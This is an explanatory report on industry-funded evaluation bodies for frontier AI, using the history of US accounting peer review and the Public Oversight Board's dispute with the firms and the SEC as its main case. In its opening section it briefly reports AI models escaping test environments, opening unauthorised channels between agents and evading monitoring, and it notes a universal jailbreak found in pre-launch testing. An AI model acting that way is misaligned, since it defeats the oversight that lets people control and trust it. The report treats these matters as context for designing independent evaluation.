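# Self-regulatory evaluation bodies for frontier AI and their independence from regulators

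## What a self-regulatory evaluation body is and whom it must be independent of

A self-regulatory evaluation body is an organisation that an industry creates and funds to check the industry's own members. In September 2026, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the three companies plan such a body for artificial intelligence, without government oversight, and hope to launch it by early 2027. Stan's (2026) *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* reports that the companies modelled it on FINRA, the private organisation that polices US brokers, although FINRA works under a government agency and the planned body would not.

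Accountants, nuclear plant operators, brokers and hospitals have all had self-regulatory evaluation bodies. Much of the argument over these bodies is about whether they are independent of the firms they check and of the government.

### The terms

In finance, such a body is usually called a self-regulatory organisation. Carson (2011), in *Self-Regulation in Securities Markets*, a World Bank working paper, finds no universally accepted definition and uses the term for a private institution that sets rules for a market, monitors whether participants follow them, and enforces them. A full-fledged organisation does all three, but some do only one or two. Monitoring matters most for an evaluation body, which may write few rules of its own and impose no fines.

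The monitoring is often peer review, in which one firm, or a team from several firms, checks the work of another firm in the same industry. Because colleagues may go easy on one another, an industry can add an oversight board, made up of outsiders who watch the self-regulatory body on the public's behalf. The regulator, by contrast, is a government agency with legal power over the industry. Many securities regulators govern themselves and are funded by fees, as Carson notes, which can make them look like private bodies, but they still report to a minister or a government department.

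A private body has statutory backing when a law obliges firms to submit to it or gives its decisions legal force. Without such a law, it can do little to a firm that refuses. At most, it can deny a member the benefits of membership or impose penalties that the members have agreed to accept, and it cannot subpoena records or witnesses. A panel of experts that examined American accounting in 2000 described these limits, and GAO's *The Accounting Profession* (2002), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, repeats them.

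### Who checks whom

American accounting before 2002 had the full chain of oversight. For example, if firm A audited a listed manufacturer, another firm, B, examined A's quality controls every three years. These were the procedures A used to keep its audits up to standard. A Peer Review Committee oversaw B's review and could impose corrective measures on A. The committee belonged to the SEC Practice Section, the self-regulatory body that the accountants' professional institute set up in 1977. The Public Oversight Board, whose five members represented the public, oversaw the Section. At the top, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, reviewed the Board's work and read the working papers of some peer reviews.

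B tested A's procedures but did not repeat the audit of the manufacturer. Each level above B was further removed from that audit, and the SEC largely reviewed the Board's review of the committee's supervision of B. If B had been lenient, the people higher up would probably have learned of it only by opening the files themselves. The committee's members were all volunteer accountants who belonged to the institute, so the Board was the first body in the chain to review the work on the public's behalf.

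Oversight starts inside the firm. Carson describes securities oversight as a four-tier pyramid, with each firm's internal controls at the base and the regulator at the top. Carson holds that those internal controls have to work under any system, self-regulatory or not.

### What an AI evaluation covers

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Developers are the companies that train these models, and evaluators are the organisations or teams that test them or check a developer's safety practices. In the commentary *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Berkeley law professor Gadinis (2026) argues that the base of the pyramid already exists in frontier AI. Every major developer publishes a safety framework that names the capabilities that would stop a launch, and Microsoft's internal review of sensitive uses has handled more than 1,900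 cases since 2019. Gadinis argues that the companies cannot themselves supply an outsider to confirm that the process took place.

An evaluation can cover four different things:

- Dangerous capabilities: what a model could help somebody do, such as break into a computer network. Here the evaluator compares test results with the thresholds in the developer's framework.
- The model's behaviour: what it does when nobody has asked for it, or when its instructions forbid it. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a law firm's digest of the news, lists behaviours that emerged in September 2026, among them escapes from test environments, unauthorised channels between AI agents and the evasion of monitoring.
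- Safeguards: whether the refusals and filters hold when a user tries to get round them. Britain's AI Security Institute received OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its launch, found a universal jailbreak (a method that defeats the safeguards generally, and not for one request only) and published the result, as Gadinis recounts.
- The developer's own commitments: whether the company ran the tests, held the reviews and reported the incidents that it had promised to.

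Checking commitments is closest to what firm B did to firm A. The evaluator examines a company's procedures, so it needs access to the company's records and staff as well as a model to test. It also needs a written standard to judge those procedures against, and Gadinis regards the lack of one as the main gap in current arrangements for AI.

### Three legal arrangements

A purely voluntary body has only the authority that its member firms give it, and those firms can leave. The commitment on frontier AI that the White House and several developers released in the autumn of 2026 is of this type. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes it as a voluntary document that sets out a path towards self-regulation.

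A voluntary body can still have some enforcement power. The accountants' institute required members who audited SEC-registered companies to work for a firm in the SEC Practice Section, so a firm that left would have put its partners' membership at risk. But only the state boards of accountancy could take away a licence, as GAO explains, so an accountant whom the institute had expelled could go on practising.

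Brokers work under a different arrangement, in which a regulator supervises the private body under a statute. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 requires a self-regulatory organisation to obtain the SEC's recognition and to police its members' compliance with federal securities law as well as its own rules. BIS's *IOSCO Principles*, a summary of the international principles that securities regulators have agreed among themselves, requires a regulator to oversee every self-regulatory organisation with real sanctions, and requires fairness and confidentiality in the use of its powers. In Carson's account, though, the private body owns and runs itself, and the regulator should not direct its operations unless self-regulation has failed.

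Under the remaining arrangement, the government accepts a private inspector's verdict in place of its own. Hospital accreditation in the United States works this way, as does vehicle certification by the German TÜV associations. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) traces the TÜV to a boiler explosion at a German brewery in 1865, after which more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. The inspector's power comes from the government's acceptance, because a pass secures permission that the state would otherwise withhold. However, a government that no longer inspects for itself cannot easily tell when the inspector has become lax.

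A regulator can accept a private body's rules without accepting its judgment of whether a company followed them. The SEC, for example, took its accounting standards from a private board for decades but itself enforced securities law against companies that broke those standards.

For frontier AI, the choice is still open. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Australia's government announced on 10 November 2026 that it would legally require developers to allow independent evaluation, backed by a new regulator and significant penalties, but that no draft law exists yet. Ten days after the announcement, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that California had proposed independent monitors for AI companies.

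### Two directions of independence

Independence from members is freedom from control by the firms under review. Firms can exert that control through money, through appointments, or by deciding what the reviewer gets to see. The Public Oversight Board's *Final Annual Report 2001* (2002) claims that the Board was independent in money and appointments because it could set its own budget and procedures and choose its own members, chair and staff. The same report gives reasons to doubt this. Dues from the accounting firms paid for the Board, and its 2001 charter initially capped its funding at $5.2 million, with more available if needed. GAO thought outsiders could read such a cap as a sign of limited support for oversight. Two of the five people who served on the Board in 2001 had also been partners in large audit firms, one of them at Arthur Andersen, the auditor of Enron, an energy company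 whose sudden failure that year discredited the whole system. A past partnership does not prove bias, and somebody on such a board has to understand auditing, but these appointments show how few expert outsiders may be available.

The same problem is more acute in AI. A small evaluator may depend on one developer's contracts. Its staff may hold shares in a former employer that they cannot yet sell, or may hope to work for the company they are assessing. Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund, into which each leading company might pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million at the spending levels they used. The fund, rather than the company, would choose and pay the assessor.

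This would free an assessor from any single developer, but not from the developers acting together. The Public Oversight Board was also funded by pooled dues, and the firms' organisation still refused it money. This matters for the planned AI body, which came from a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. He expects funding to "likely mostly come from industry", CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* reports. A body controlled by its members can also end up controlled by the largest of them. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, has accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety.

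An evaluation body is independent of the regulator if it is free to reach and publish findings without the government's approval. The international principles for securities markets assume that the regulator is free of day-to-day political control. Gadinis argues that the United States can no longer offer such a regulator. He reads the Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* as leaving every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answerable to the White House. If he is right, a body that reports to a Treasury official, as the Treasury has proposed for AI, would answer to someone the President can dismiss at will.

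He prefers the design of the International Accounting Standards Board. Since 2001 its members have worked full time, had no ties to any firm, and been paid by a foundation they do not control. Since 2009 a group of regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board but nothing else. This is a good precedent for writing rules but a weaker one for inspection, because a standard-setter never has to publish a damaging finding about a particular company. Industry and government both have most reason to interfere when such a finding is to be published.

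Independence from industry and independence from government are in tension, because the obvious way to make a body less dependent on its members is to give it more help from the state. A law can make membership compulsory, secure funding and grant subpoena power. But a firm may tell an inspector less if it expects the regulator to read the notes, and an administration that can protect a body from the industry can also pressure it. A body that keeps its distance from government avoids those risks but may be left dependent on its members. In 2002 GAO judged that this had happened in accounting. It called the self-regulatory system "broken" and criticised its reliance on the profession's voluntary contributions. It also found the SEC's oversight of the system ineffective, so having a regulator oversee the system had not been enough.

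The trade-off is not fixed, however, because a statute can also protect candour. According to GAO, the accountants' body had no legal power to keep its investigative files confidential, which delayed its disciplinary cases. In its last months, the Public Oversight Board asked Congress for a private institute with that protection, subpoena power, and funding from public company fees instead of auditors' dues. This use of state power was meant to make the institute independent of the audit firms. To limit government control as well, only a two-thirds vote of the board could have removed a member, although government officials would have chosen the first board.

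### What overseers and regulators disagree about

People arguing over such a body tend to confuse four subjects. Two of them are the scope of a review (which firms, which records, how deep) and its funding. These are easy to mix up because whoever pays for a review can narrow it without arguing about its scope. The SEC had asked the Public Oversight Board for special reviews of whether audit firms were complying with the rules on independence from their clients. In May 2000 the SEC Practice Section told the Board that it would not pay for them. The large firms and the SEC then agreed on more limited reviews, but according to the Board, even those never took place.

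Findings are a separate matter, because two checkers can examine the same firm and reach different verdicts, or agree on the facts and differ over what to publish. The outcome then depends heavily on who sees the draft. The expert panel of 2000 wanted the profession to consider treating the Board as the client of each peer review, so that the reviewer would answer to it, but the accountants' institute declined. GAO urged that the Board's successor at least see draft reports early, so it could make sure reviewers had traced problems to their causes.

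The last subject is whether the body should exist at all. No charter settles that, and a regulator can reopen the question without consulting anyone below it. On 17 January 2002, after talks with the accounting profession that excluded the Public Oversight Board, the SEC's chairman, Harvey Pitt, announced a plan for a new private body to oversee accountants. The Board voted to dissolve itself three days later.

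## Accounting firms reviewing one another, 1977 to 2002

American accountants adopted peer review in 1977 to avoid a federal law. Congress had left the auditing of public companies to private firms in the 1930s and made only minor changes over the next four decades. Then the Penn Central Railroad failed, in the largest bankruptcy since the 1930s. A Senate subcommittee under Frank Church also learned that American companies had bribed foreign officials and hidden the payments from their auditors. In 1977 Senator Lee Metcalf held hearings on whether the accounting profession needed federal regulation.

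The profession responded with its own programme. Charles Bowsher, the last chairman of the Public Oversight Board, told the Senate Banking Committee in March 2002 that the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants had created the SEC Practice Section "as an alternative to legislation", after consulting the SEC and winning the support of the leading firms. Peer review was to be its central element. Metcalf's subcommittee had wanted much more. It recommended closer regulation of accountants and government control of the standards they worked to, according to *No Eulogy upon the Demise of the Public Oversight Board* (Bravick, 2007), a student paper fiercely critical of the Board.

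The institute was open about wanting to limit government intervention. Charles Kaiser, a former chairman, wrote in 1989 that self-regulation "reduces unnecessary, costly governmental intervention" (quoted in Hilary and Lennox, 2005, *The credibility of self-regulation*). The institute therefore wanted peer review both to improve audits and to prove to Congress that no law was necessary. A damning public report on a major firm might have helped improve audits, but it would have weakened the case against a law.

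By 2001 the Section had about 1,200 member firms, which audited about 17,000 public companies. The Public Oversight Board counted 368 peer reviews in the 2000–2001 review year, 112 of them at firms with no SEC-registered clients.

### One review, step by step

The firm under review chose its reviewer. It could hire another firm, use an association of accounting firms, or ask the institute to appoint a team. Hilary and Lennox studied 1,001 reviews. In 914 of them the firm had hired another firm, in 73 it had used an association, and in only 14 had the institute appointed the team.

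The institute barred two firms from reviewing each other, and Hilary and Lennox found no breach of this rule. But the rule still allowed reviews to run in a circle among three or more firms. In the 2001–2002 review year, Deloitte & Touche reviewed Arthur Andersen, and KPMG reviewed Ernst & Young. All four belonged to the Big Five, the largest American audit firms. In so small a group, a firm that reviewed one member could expect another member to review it before long.

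According to GAO, a reviewing firm needed an unqualified report on its own last peer review, and the Section's Peer Review Committee could reject a firm it thought unsuitable. In 2002 the committee was still planning a rule to stop one partner from leading more than two consecutive reviews of the same large firm, although the institute told GAO that the large firms already kept to that limit.

Each triennial review produced one report on the whole firm, however many offices it had. Reviewers interviewed staff and read a sample of working papers, the files in which auditors record what they checked and concluded. They assessed the firm's controls in five areas: independence from clients, staff management and training, client acceptance, the conduct of audits, and the firm's own monitoring. They also checked whether the firm followed the Section's membership rules, which included rotating the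 partner in charge of each public company's audit.

The reviewers worked from a sample of audits, so nobody expected them to find every significant weakness. A sample can show that a firm often skips a required step, but it can easily miss one very bad audit among hundreds of adequate ones. Critics also argued that a firm could prepare for its review by tidying its documents and coaching its staff.

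Peer reviewers normally left out any audit that was the subject of a lawsuit, probably because the law did not protect the profession's investigative files and a plaintiff might have used a reviewer's written criticisms as evidence. This excluded many of the audits that most needed a second look.

At the end the reviewers issued one of four grades, which Hilary and Lennox define as follows:

- Clean: the reviewers found no significant weakness, meaning nothing that left more than a remote possibility that the firm had broken auditing standards.
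- Unmodified with weaknesses: the weaknesses were significant but not serious. One such report noted that several financial statements lacked required disclosures.
- Modified: the weaknesses were serious.
- Adverse: the weaknesses were very serious. In one case, five of the six audits that the reviewers examined were substandard.

The reviewers could add a letter of comments to their report, and the firm replied to the letter in writing. The Peer Review Committee considered all three documents and put them in a public file once it had accepted them. The file was not available online until December 2001. The Public Oversight Board warned that even an unmodified (favorable) report gave no assurance about an individual audit and did not guarantee that the firm's clients would never have to restate their accounts.

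A bad report usually led to supervision. Between 1978 and the middle of 2001 the committee imposed oversight of a firm's internal monitoring 476 times and follow-up by the reviewer or a committee member 251 times. It required a firm to hire an outside consultant 137 times, for example to check financial statements before the firm signed off on them. It moved a firm's next review to an earlier date 55 times.

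Expulsion was the last resort, and a firm that cooperated could apparently remain a member even after an adverse report, the lowest grade. In December 2001 a hearing panel voted to expel one firm that had received an adverse report on its 1999 review. The committee had accepted that report on the understanding that the firm would take certain remedial steps, and it recommended a sanction only when the firm failed to take them.

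### The committee for alleged audit failures

When a lawsuit kept an audit out of peer review, a separate body, the Quality Control Inquiry Committee, looked into the case. A member firm had 30 days to report any suit alleging that it had botched the audit of an SEC-registered company. The committee started work almost immediately, whereas the institute's ethics division waited for the litigation to end, often for years. The committee examined whether the allegations pointed to a fault in the firm's quality controls or in professional standards, but did not rule on the lawsuit itself. It could also refer individual auditors to the ethics division.

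Although this was the obvious place to study a failed audit closely, the committee did not meet the auditors and only occasionally read their working papers. It relied instead on public documents and on interviews with others at the same firm who had looked into the matter. The Board admired the committee's diligence but wanted its successor to have subpoena power, so that investigators could question the auditors and obtain their files.

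Even with these limits, the committee often found fault. It summarised 177 cases, most of them closed since 1999, and in 57 it recommended that the ethics division open an investigation or consider doing so. It saw signs of fraud by the client's management in 65 cases and also questioned the auditors' work in 34 of those, so it did not always excuse auditors whom a client had deceived. However, GAO points out that the committee did not publish the corrective actions it imposed on firms, so investors could not tell which firms had needed correcting.

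From January 2001, a referral to the ethics division had quicker consequences. While the division waited for the courts, the firm had to dismiss or retire the audit partner, take the partner off public-company audits, or place those audits under extra supervision. The Board and the Section told GAO that these were effectively "career ending actions". But the rule bound only members of the Section, so it did not restrict a partner who moved to a firm outside it.

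### Early warnings and early improvements

Two senior officials doubted the arrangement from the start. John Burton, who had been the SEC's chief accountant when the reforms were made, told a House committee in 1978 that people would probably see peer review as "mutual back scratching". He also thought it highly doubtful that a part-time oversight board could replace regulation by statute. Harold Williams, then the SEC's chairman, said in January 1978 that the Public Oversight Board's credibility would depend on its independence, including its willingness to criticise publicly. In February 2002 Williams told the Senate Banking Committee that peer review was "too incestuous" and that the country needed a system independent of the profession.

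Burton's remark was partly a prediction about how peer review would look. A review can look like an exchange of favours and still be honest, so the later unpopularity of peer review does not by itself prove that reviewers went easy on one another.

Bowsher believed that both men's warnings had come true by 2002, but also that the early reviews' recommendations had brought substantive improvements in quality controls at large and small firms. He gave the Senate no figures for the improvements, but he was asking Congress to replace the system and had little to gain in that hearing by praising its early years. His account is also plausible, because a firm that had never let outsiders examine its procedures probably had some basic gaps that were easy to find and fix. Later reviews would have had to look for subtler problems, such as poor judgment on a difficult audit, which a check on written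 procedures is badly suited to finding.

The SEC's confidence in peer review also faded. It had access to peer review files under a 1982 agreement, and in some years it gave an opinion in its annual report on whether the process improved firms' quality controls. It gave none in its reports for 2000 and 2001.

### What the Panel on Audit Effectiveness found

In September 1998 the SEC asked for a thorough examination of how well audits worked, and the Public Oversight Board appointed the eight-member Panel on Audit Effectiveness to carry it out. The panel published its *Report and Recommendations* in 2000. The eight largest audit firms paid for the study, and the panel's chair, Shaun O'Malley, had once headed Price Waterhouse.

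The Panel's staff directed new in-depth reviews of public-company audits at the eight firms instead of relying on existing peer reviews. Panel members attended most of the new reviews. This "Quasi Peer Review" put more weight on the quality of the audit work than ordinary peer review did. The results were generally good, and the Panel concluded that the profession and its audits were "fundamentally sound". But it worried that firms might have narrowed their audits and tested less while redesigning their methods. It wanted every audit to include a phase in which the auditors assumed that managers might be lying, colluding or forging documents.

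The Panel on Audit Effectiveness credited peer review with much of the Section's early success, but it wanted a stricter process. It recommended that reviewers visit the largest firms every year, spend less time on routine compliance, talk more to the people who had done the audits, and concentrate on the difficult issues facing a client's industry.

The Panel's most telling criticism concerned the standards reviewers applied, which it believed were so broad that a firm with weaker practices could still receive an unqualified report. This problem is different from firms doing each other favors, and changing the reviewers would not solve it, because even an honest and well-trained reviewer has no grounds for failing a firm if the standard does not say what the firm should have done. An institute task force tentatively decided to put more detail into an accompanying guide rather than into the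 standards themselves.

The profession slowly adopted many of the other ideas. In 2001–2002 the Section tried out new procedures at the 13 largest firms, including focus groups with seniors and managers, the staff who ran audits day to day. It postponed the full reviews of four of these firms to make room for the extra work. At four others, PricewaterhouseCoopers, Deloitte, KPMG and J. H. Cohn, reviewers carried out nearly all of a new set of annual checks but issued no reports because this was a trial.

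The Panel's verdict on audit quality deserves some weight because its reviewers examined actual audits in depth, and it is evidence against the view that American auditing was bad throughout. But Arthur Andersen, one of the eight firms in the Panel's study, audited Enron, which later restated its accounts for every year from 1997 to 2000. The Panel could learn how well the large firms usually worked and still miss their worst audit.

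### Deloitte's review of Arthur Andersen

Deloitte had almost finished its peer review of Andersen when the Enron scandal broke. In November 2001, less than a week before Deloitte was due to present its conclusions to Andersen, Enron announced that it would restate four years of audited accounts and the first two quarters of 2001. Lawsuits against Andersen soon followed.

Deloitte extended its review at Andersen's request. Its original sample had not included the Houston office, which was mainly responsible for the Enron audit, so Deloitte now examined a selection of audits there. It also reviewed Andersen's policies, training and guidance on the subjects of the restatement, including energy trading contracts and special purpose entities (separate companies that a business sets up for a narrow purpose, sometimes to keep debts off its own accounts). Deloitte then checked how Andersen's auditors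 had handled those subjects in Houston and three other offices.

Deloitte's review of Andersen did not cover the Enron audits because they were in litigation, and the Section's standards typically excluded such audits. Deloitte gave Andersen an unmodified report with a letter of comments. The Public Oversight Board's staff spent about 700 hours overseeing the review, compared with just over 400 on KPMG's review of Ernst & Young. They read Deloitte's working papers, visited most of the same offices, and agreed with its decision.

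Leniency between rivals, Burton's "back-scratching", cannot fully explain this episode, although Deloitte may well have been too gentle. The Board's staff reached the same conclusion as Deloitte, and a reviewer with no connection to the industry would have had to leave out the Enron files under the same rule. The review could at most show that Andersen's procedures looked adequate on other audits.

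The Enron audits were left to the Quality Control Inquiry Committee. On 17 January 2002 the Board urged it to examine them for defects in Andersen's quality controls. By the time the Board published its final report that spring, the committee had set up a task force and analysed the complaints but had not yet met Andersen's representatives.

According to a 2002 *Wall Street Journal* article quoted by Bravick, no large accounting firm had ever received an unfavourable review. McGladrey & Pullen, one of the 13 largest firms, may be an exception. The Board's report records that Ernst & Young gave it a modified report because practices that had recently merged into the firm had not checked some work thoroughly enough before releasing it. None of the work that fell short of professional standards involved an SEC-registered company. The same report describes full reviews of three of the Big Five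 firms (PricewaterhouseCoopers, Andersen, and Ernst & Young), all of which passed with unmodified reports.

### Whether the grades meant anything

If reviewers had only been doing one another favours, their grades would have contained no useful information about audit firms. Hilary and Lennox tested this by counting the SEC-registered clients that each of 1,001 firms gained and lost in the 12 months after its most recent review, issued between 1997 and 2003. They left out Andersen. They also ignored cases in which the auditor had resigned, because a good auditor may drop a risky client and a poor one may pick it up.

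Firms with clean reports had an average net gain in clients of 3.5%. Firms with unmodified reports that listed weaknesses lost 0.3%, and firms with modified or adverse reports lost 6.8%. The pattern held when the study controlled for other characteristics of the firms.

Hilary and Lennox give two reasons to doubt that clients left badly graded firms because they already knew the firms were poor. They found no significant link between a firm's grade and the clients it gained or lost in the 12 months before the report came out. They also found that clients' decisions were associated only with weaknesses that clients could not have noticed for themselves. In a survey they cite, 28% of audit committees, the groups of directors who deal with a company's auditor, had looked at peer review reports before choosing a firm, which makes it more believable that clients were responding to the reports.

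Reviewers did give some firms bad grades, and clients learned something new from the grades. This is good evidence against the cruder version of the charge that firms traded favorable reviews. The study does not conclude that the system was sound, since some firms may have had serious weaknesses that their reviewers missed.

The study also covers mostly small firms. The typical firm in the sample had 25 staff and one SEC-registered client, and about three-quarters of the firms had no net change in clients. Because the sample excluded Andersen and included only one review per firm, the Big Five could account for at most four of the 1,001 reviews. The results provide almost no evidence about whether the largest firms, whose audits mattered most to investors, were honest with one another.

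Clients' reactions also cannot show whether the grading was strict enough, because grades can rank firms correctly and still be too generous to all of them. If every reviewer overlooked one serious weakness at every firm, the firms with adverse reports would still be worse than those with clean ones, and clients would still be right to prefer the firms with clean reports.

Settling that question would require comparing peer reviewers' findings with those of a stricter inspector. In 2002 Congress created a possible one, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), whose own staff took over inspecting firms that audit public companies. Hilary and Lennox were not sure it would find more problems. Like peer reviewers, its inspectors interviewed staff and read documents, and firms knew in advance that they were coming, so a firm could still try to hide its problems. The choice between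 self-regulation and independent regulation was still controversial more than a decade later, when Löhlein (2016) compared the research on the two systems in *From peer review to PCAOB inspections*.

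## The Public Oversight Board's dispute with the firms and the SEC

In its last two years, the Public Oversight Board came into conflict with the accounting firms that funded it, and then with the SEC, which had helped set it up. When the firms' organisation stopped paying for a set of reviews in 2000, the SEC's chairman publicly supported the Board. In the winter of 2001–2002, his successor negotiated a new system with the firms without including the Board, and the Board dissolved itself.

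### Five outsiders on the firms' money

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) created the Board in 1977, in consultation with the SEC, and eminent people served on it. Its first chairman was John McCloy, a former US high commissioner for Germany. Melvin Laird, a former Secretary of Defense, served for 17 years. By 2001 the chairman was Charles Bowsher, who had run GAO from 1981 to 1996. The other members were Donald Kirk, a former chairman of the private board that sets American accounting standards; Norman Augustine, a former head of the defence company Lockheed Martin; John Biggs, who ran the pension company TIAA-CREF; and Aulana Peters, a former SEC commissioner.

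The Board met only eight times in 2001. A small staff did the daily work under Jerry Sullivan, a retired partner of one of the large audit firms.

The Board could observe the profession's committees, read peer reviewers' files and publish criticism. In 1980 the SEC described this role as the "conscience and critic" of self-regulation. But the Board could not punish a firm or force it to hand over documents. It could set its own budget, but this freedom mattered only as long as the SEC Practice Section kept paying for it out of the firms' dues.

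### The reviews of 2000

American rules forbid auditors to invest in the companies they audit. On 9 December 1999 Lynn Turner, the SEC's chief accountant, asked the Board to check whether audit firms were obeying this and the other rules on independence from clients. The Board agreed on 21 December. Two weeks later the SEC announced that an internal investigation at PricewaterhouseCoopers had found more than 8,000 violations, some of them minor. The firm's staff or their relatives held investments in half of its audit clients, according to CFO, a magazine for finance executives. Some people suspected that the other large firms had similar violations.

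The Board planned to check the eight largest firms. All had agreed to improve how they tracked their employees' investments, but a few did not want outsiders examining past years. Stephen Butler, the chairman of KPMG, saw no value in doing so and told CFO magazine in March 2000, "We're not going back to audit years of investments."

That spring the Board presented its work plan to a planning subcommittee of the SEC Practice Section, and Bowsher asked for one firm to volunteer to help revise it. The Section's director, Brumbeloe (2000), sent Sullivan the subcommittee's answer on 3 May. The Section would not pay any invoices for the special reviews until it and the Board had decided that the reviews would take place and all parties had agreed on the work plan. It also deferred the request for a volunteer.

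A week later the SEC's chairman, Levitt (2000), made the dispute public in *Renewing the Covenant With Investors*, a speech at New York University. He called the decision "a significant setback to self-regulation and independent oversight" and said the profession had until then always funded the Board with "no strings". He quoted Laird, who considered the decision the worst incident in his 17 years on the Board, and Bowsher, who said that such conduct "cuts out the heart of independent oversight". Levitt asked every major firm to repudiate the decision, as Ernst & Young and PricewaterhouseCoopers already had.

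James Schiro, the chief executive of PricewaterhouseCoopers, kept criticising the AICPA in public. *PwC's Schiro Supports Industry Oversight Board* (Consulting Magazine) reports that he promised to pay his firm's share of the cost and urged the other firms to do the same. He had a commercial reason as well as a principled one, because the violations at his own firm were already public and any violations at its rivals were not. The heads of KPMG, Deloitte and Andersen sent their own joint response to the speech on 18 May (Butler, Copeland and Grafton, 2000, *Letter to SEC Chairman Arthur Levitt*). The Big Five were therefore divided, and the Board later acknowledged that several of them had supported it even when relations were at their worst.

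The profession replied that its critics had misread the letter. *SEC Renews Push for More Oversight of Auditors* (2000), in the AICPA's own *Journal of Accountancy*, described the funding as temporarily suspended until the Section, the Board and the SEC agreed on the scope of the reviews. An AICPA vice president said the institute had since restored the funding in full. Brumbeloe told *CFO* magazine that he had meant to suspend the work, not to threaten its funding.

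His letter partly supports his claim. It set a condition for payment, and a funder can reasonably ask for an agreed plan before paying for a large project. But the Section wanted a say in whether the reviews would happen at all, as well as in their scope, although the Board had already accepted the SEC's request. An overseer that needs the firms' consent for each inquiry can investigate only what they allow. The suspension also had no end date, and the work stopped while it lasted. The SEC was still describing the suspension as a cut-off in September.

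### A settlement with narrower reviews

Under a settlement that the SEC and the Big Five signed in June 2000, the firms would check themselves for forbidden investments over a period of nine to twelve months, under the oversight of independent lawyers. They would report violations to the SEC and to the affected clients' audit committees, and in return the SEC would forgo enforcement action over all but the most serious. The Board would examine the systems by which each firm tried to prevent violations, and its public reports would not disclose any violations. In a letter dated 13 September, the SEC (2000) asked the Board to carry out this examination "in lieu of" the special reviews. It also wanted to know promptly if the Section or any firm objected to paying.

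Both sides compromised. KPMG accepted the examination of past investments that Butler had ruled out in March. The Board had planned to determine whether firms were obeying the rules, but would now report only on whether their controls were well designed and working. The dispute over payment had both delayed the reviews and changed their scope.

The firms' own checks were complete by July 2001, but the Board's reviews never moved beyond preparation. The Board started planning in November 2000, asked the firms for documents in July 2001, and sent them its detailed test programmes in October 2001 and January 2002. By mid-January 2002 it still had not received the documents or been able to conclude the confidentiality agreement it had been seeking with the firms since July.

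The Public Oversight Board blamed "some of the firms" for the delay. The Board had also been slow, asking for documents only after the six months it was supposed to test had ended, but that does not explain why the firms then withheld them for another six months. Restoring the funding had not been enough, because the firms also controlled access to their records and no law required them to grant it.

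### The charter of February 2001

The Board was also negotiating a charter while it argued about the reviews. It had worked under bylaws since 1977 and decided in December 1999 that a formal charter would make it more independent. Levitt backed the Board's draft in his New York speech and again in his *Remarks to the Panel on Audit Effectiveness*, where he endorsed unconditional funding and the authority to carry out special reviews.

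The AICPA had to sign the charter too, and agreement took 14 months. The AICPA and the large firms wanted a limit on the Board's funding, which the Panel on Audit Effectiveness had advised against. For many months they also opposed letting the Board approve the nominees to chair the Section's executive committee and the Auditing Standards Board, which writes the rules for conducting an audit, although they conceded that the Board had in effect been approving such nominees informally for years. Over the same period, the SEC was trying to restrict the consulting work that audit firms could sell to their audit clients. This work was a growing part of the firms' income, and the Board believed that its charter had become "hostage" to the dispute over it.

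The charter took effect on 9 February 2001. The Board gained a larger staff and budget, and for the first time it oversaw the setting of auditing standards and auditor independence rules. In exchange, it accepted the initial ceiling of $5.2 million. It also had to choose new members from a nominating committee's slate, which qualifies its claim to appoint its own members.

The ceiling probably did little harm, although it attracted the most criticism. It was not a fixed limit, and the Board did not blame a shortage of funds for the failure of its reviews in 2001. The charter left more serious weaknesses unchanged. The Board's money still came from the firms' dues, and the Board still could not compel anyone to produce a document. It also lost part of its new remit within five months. The Independence Standards Board, a private body that wrote rules on auditors' independence, voted in July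 2001 to close because the AICPA and the SEC both disagreed with its work, for different reasons.

One provision of the charter, Section IX, let the Board end its own existence. The Board used it less than a year later.

### The plan made without the Board

Enron filed for bankruptcy in early December 2001, and Harvey Pitt, who had succeeded Levitt at the SEC that summer, began planning a new system of oversight. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report that the Board cited, he invited the chief executives of the Big Five to private meetings between 4 December and 17 January.

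Bowsher learned of the talks at a dinner the Board gave on 4 December, when Barry Melancon, the president of the AICPA, told him the profession and the SEC were working on changes to how the profession was governed. Bowsher asked to be consulted before any announcement, and Melancon assured him he would be. On 4 January 2002 Bowsher, Peters and Sullivan repeated the request to the Section's executive committee and received the same assurance. Pitt left Bowsher a voice message on 10 January. Bowsher called back twice but did not hear from him again.

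On 17 January, a few hours before Pitt's press conference, Melancon and the Section's chairman telephoned Bowsher to outline the plan. Bowsher asked what role the Board would have in it, and Melancon replied that it would have none because it would be redundant. A reporter asked Pitt a similar question that afternoon, and he did not answer it. Pitt, the SEC's chairman, had represented accounting firms in private practice, and John Coffee, a professor of securities law at Columbia, criticised him for letting an industry design its own regulation "in negotiations with its former lawyer".

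This is the Board's version of events, which includes dates and names. Pitt's voice message suggests he may have intended to speak to Bowsher before the announcement, though by then the firms had been discussing the plan with Pitt for five weeks.

Kirk resigned on 18 January. Two days later, the Board voted unanimously to disband by 31 March. Its final report records five members voting, although Kirk had already resigned and only four members signed the report. The Public Oversight Board's *About the POB* (2003) reproduces the resolution, which described the existing self-regulatory structure as "now rendered largely ineffectual".

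In its letter to Pitt the next day, the Public Oversight Board (2002) protested that nobody had consulted the one body charged with representing the public interest. Pitt (2002) replied on 22 January, urging the Board to reconsider. He said it was "incorrect" to assume that the new structure would leave the Board out. He explained that his proposal was preliminary and would put a Public Accountability Board outside the AICPA. This was the opposite of what Melancon had told Bowsher five days earlier. Melancon may have misunderstood the plan, or Pitt may have made room for the Board only after it threatened to leave.

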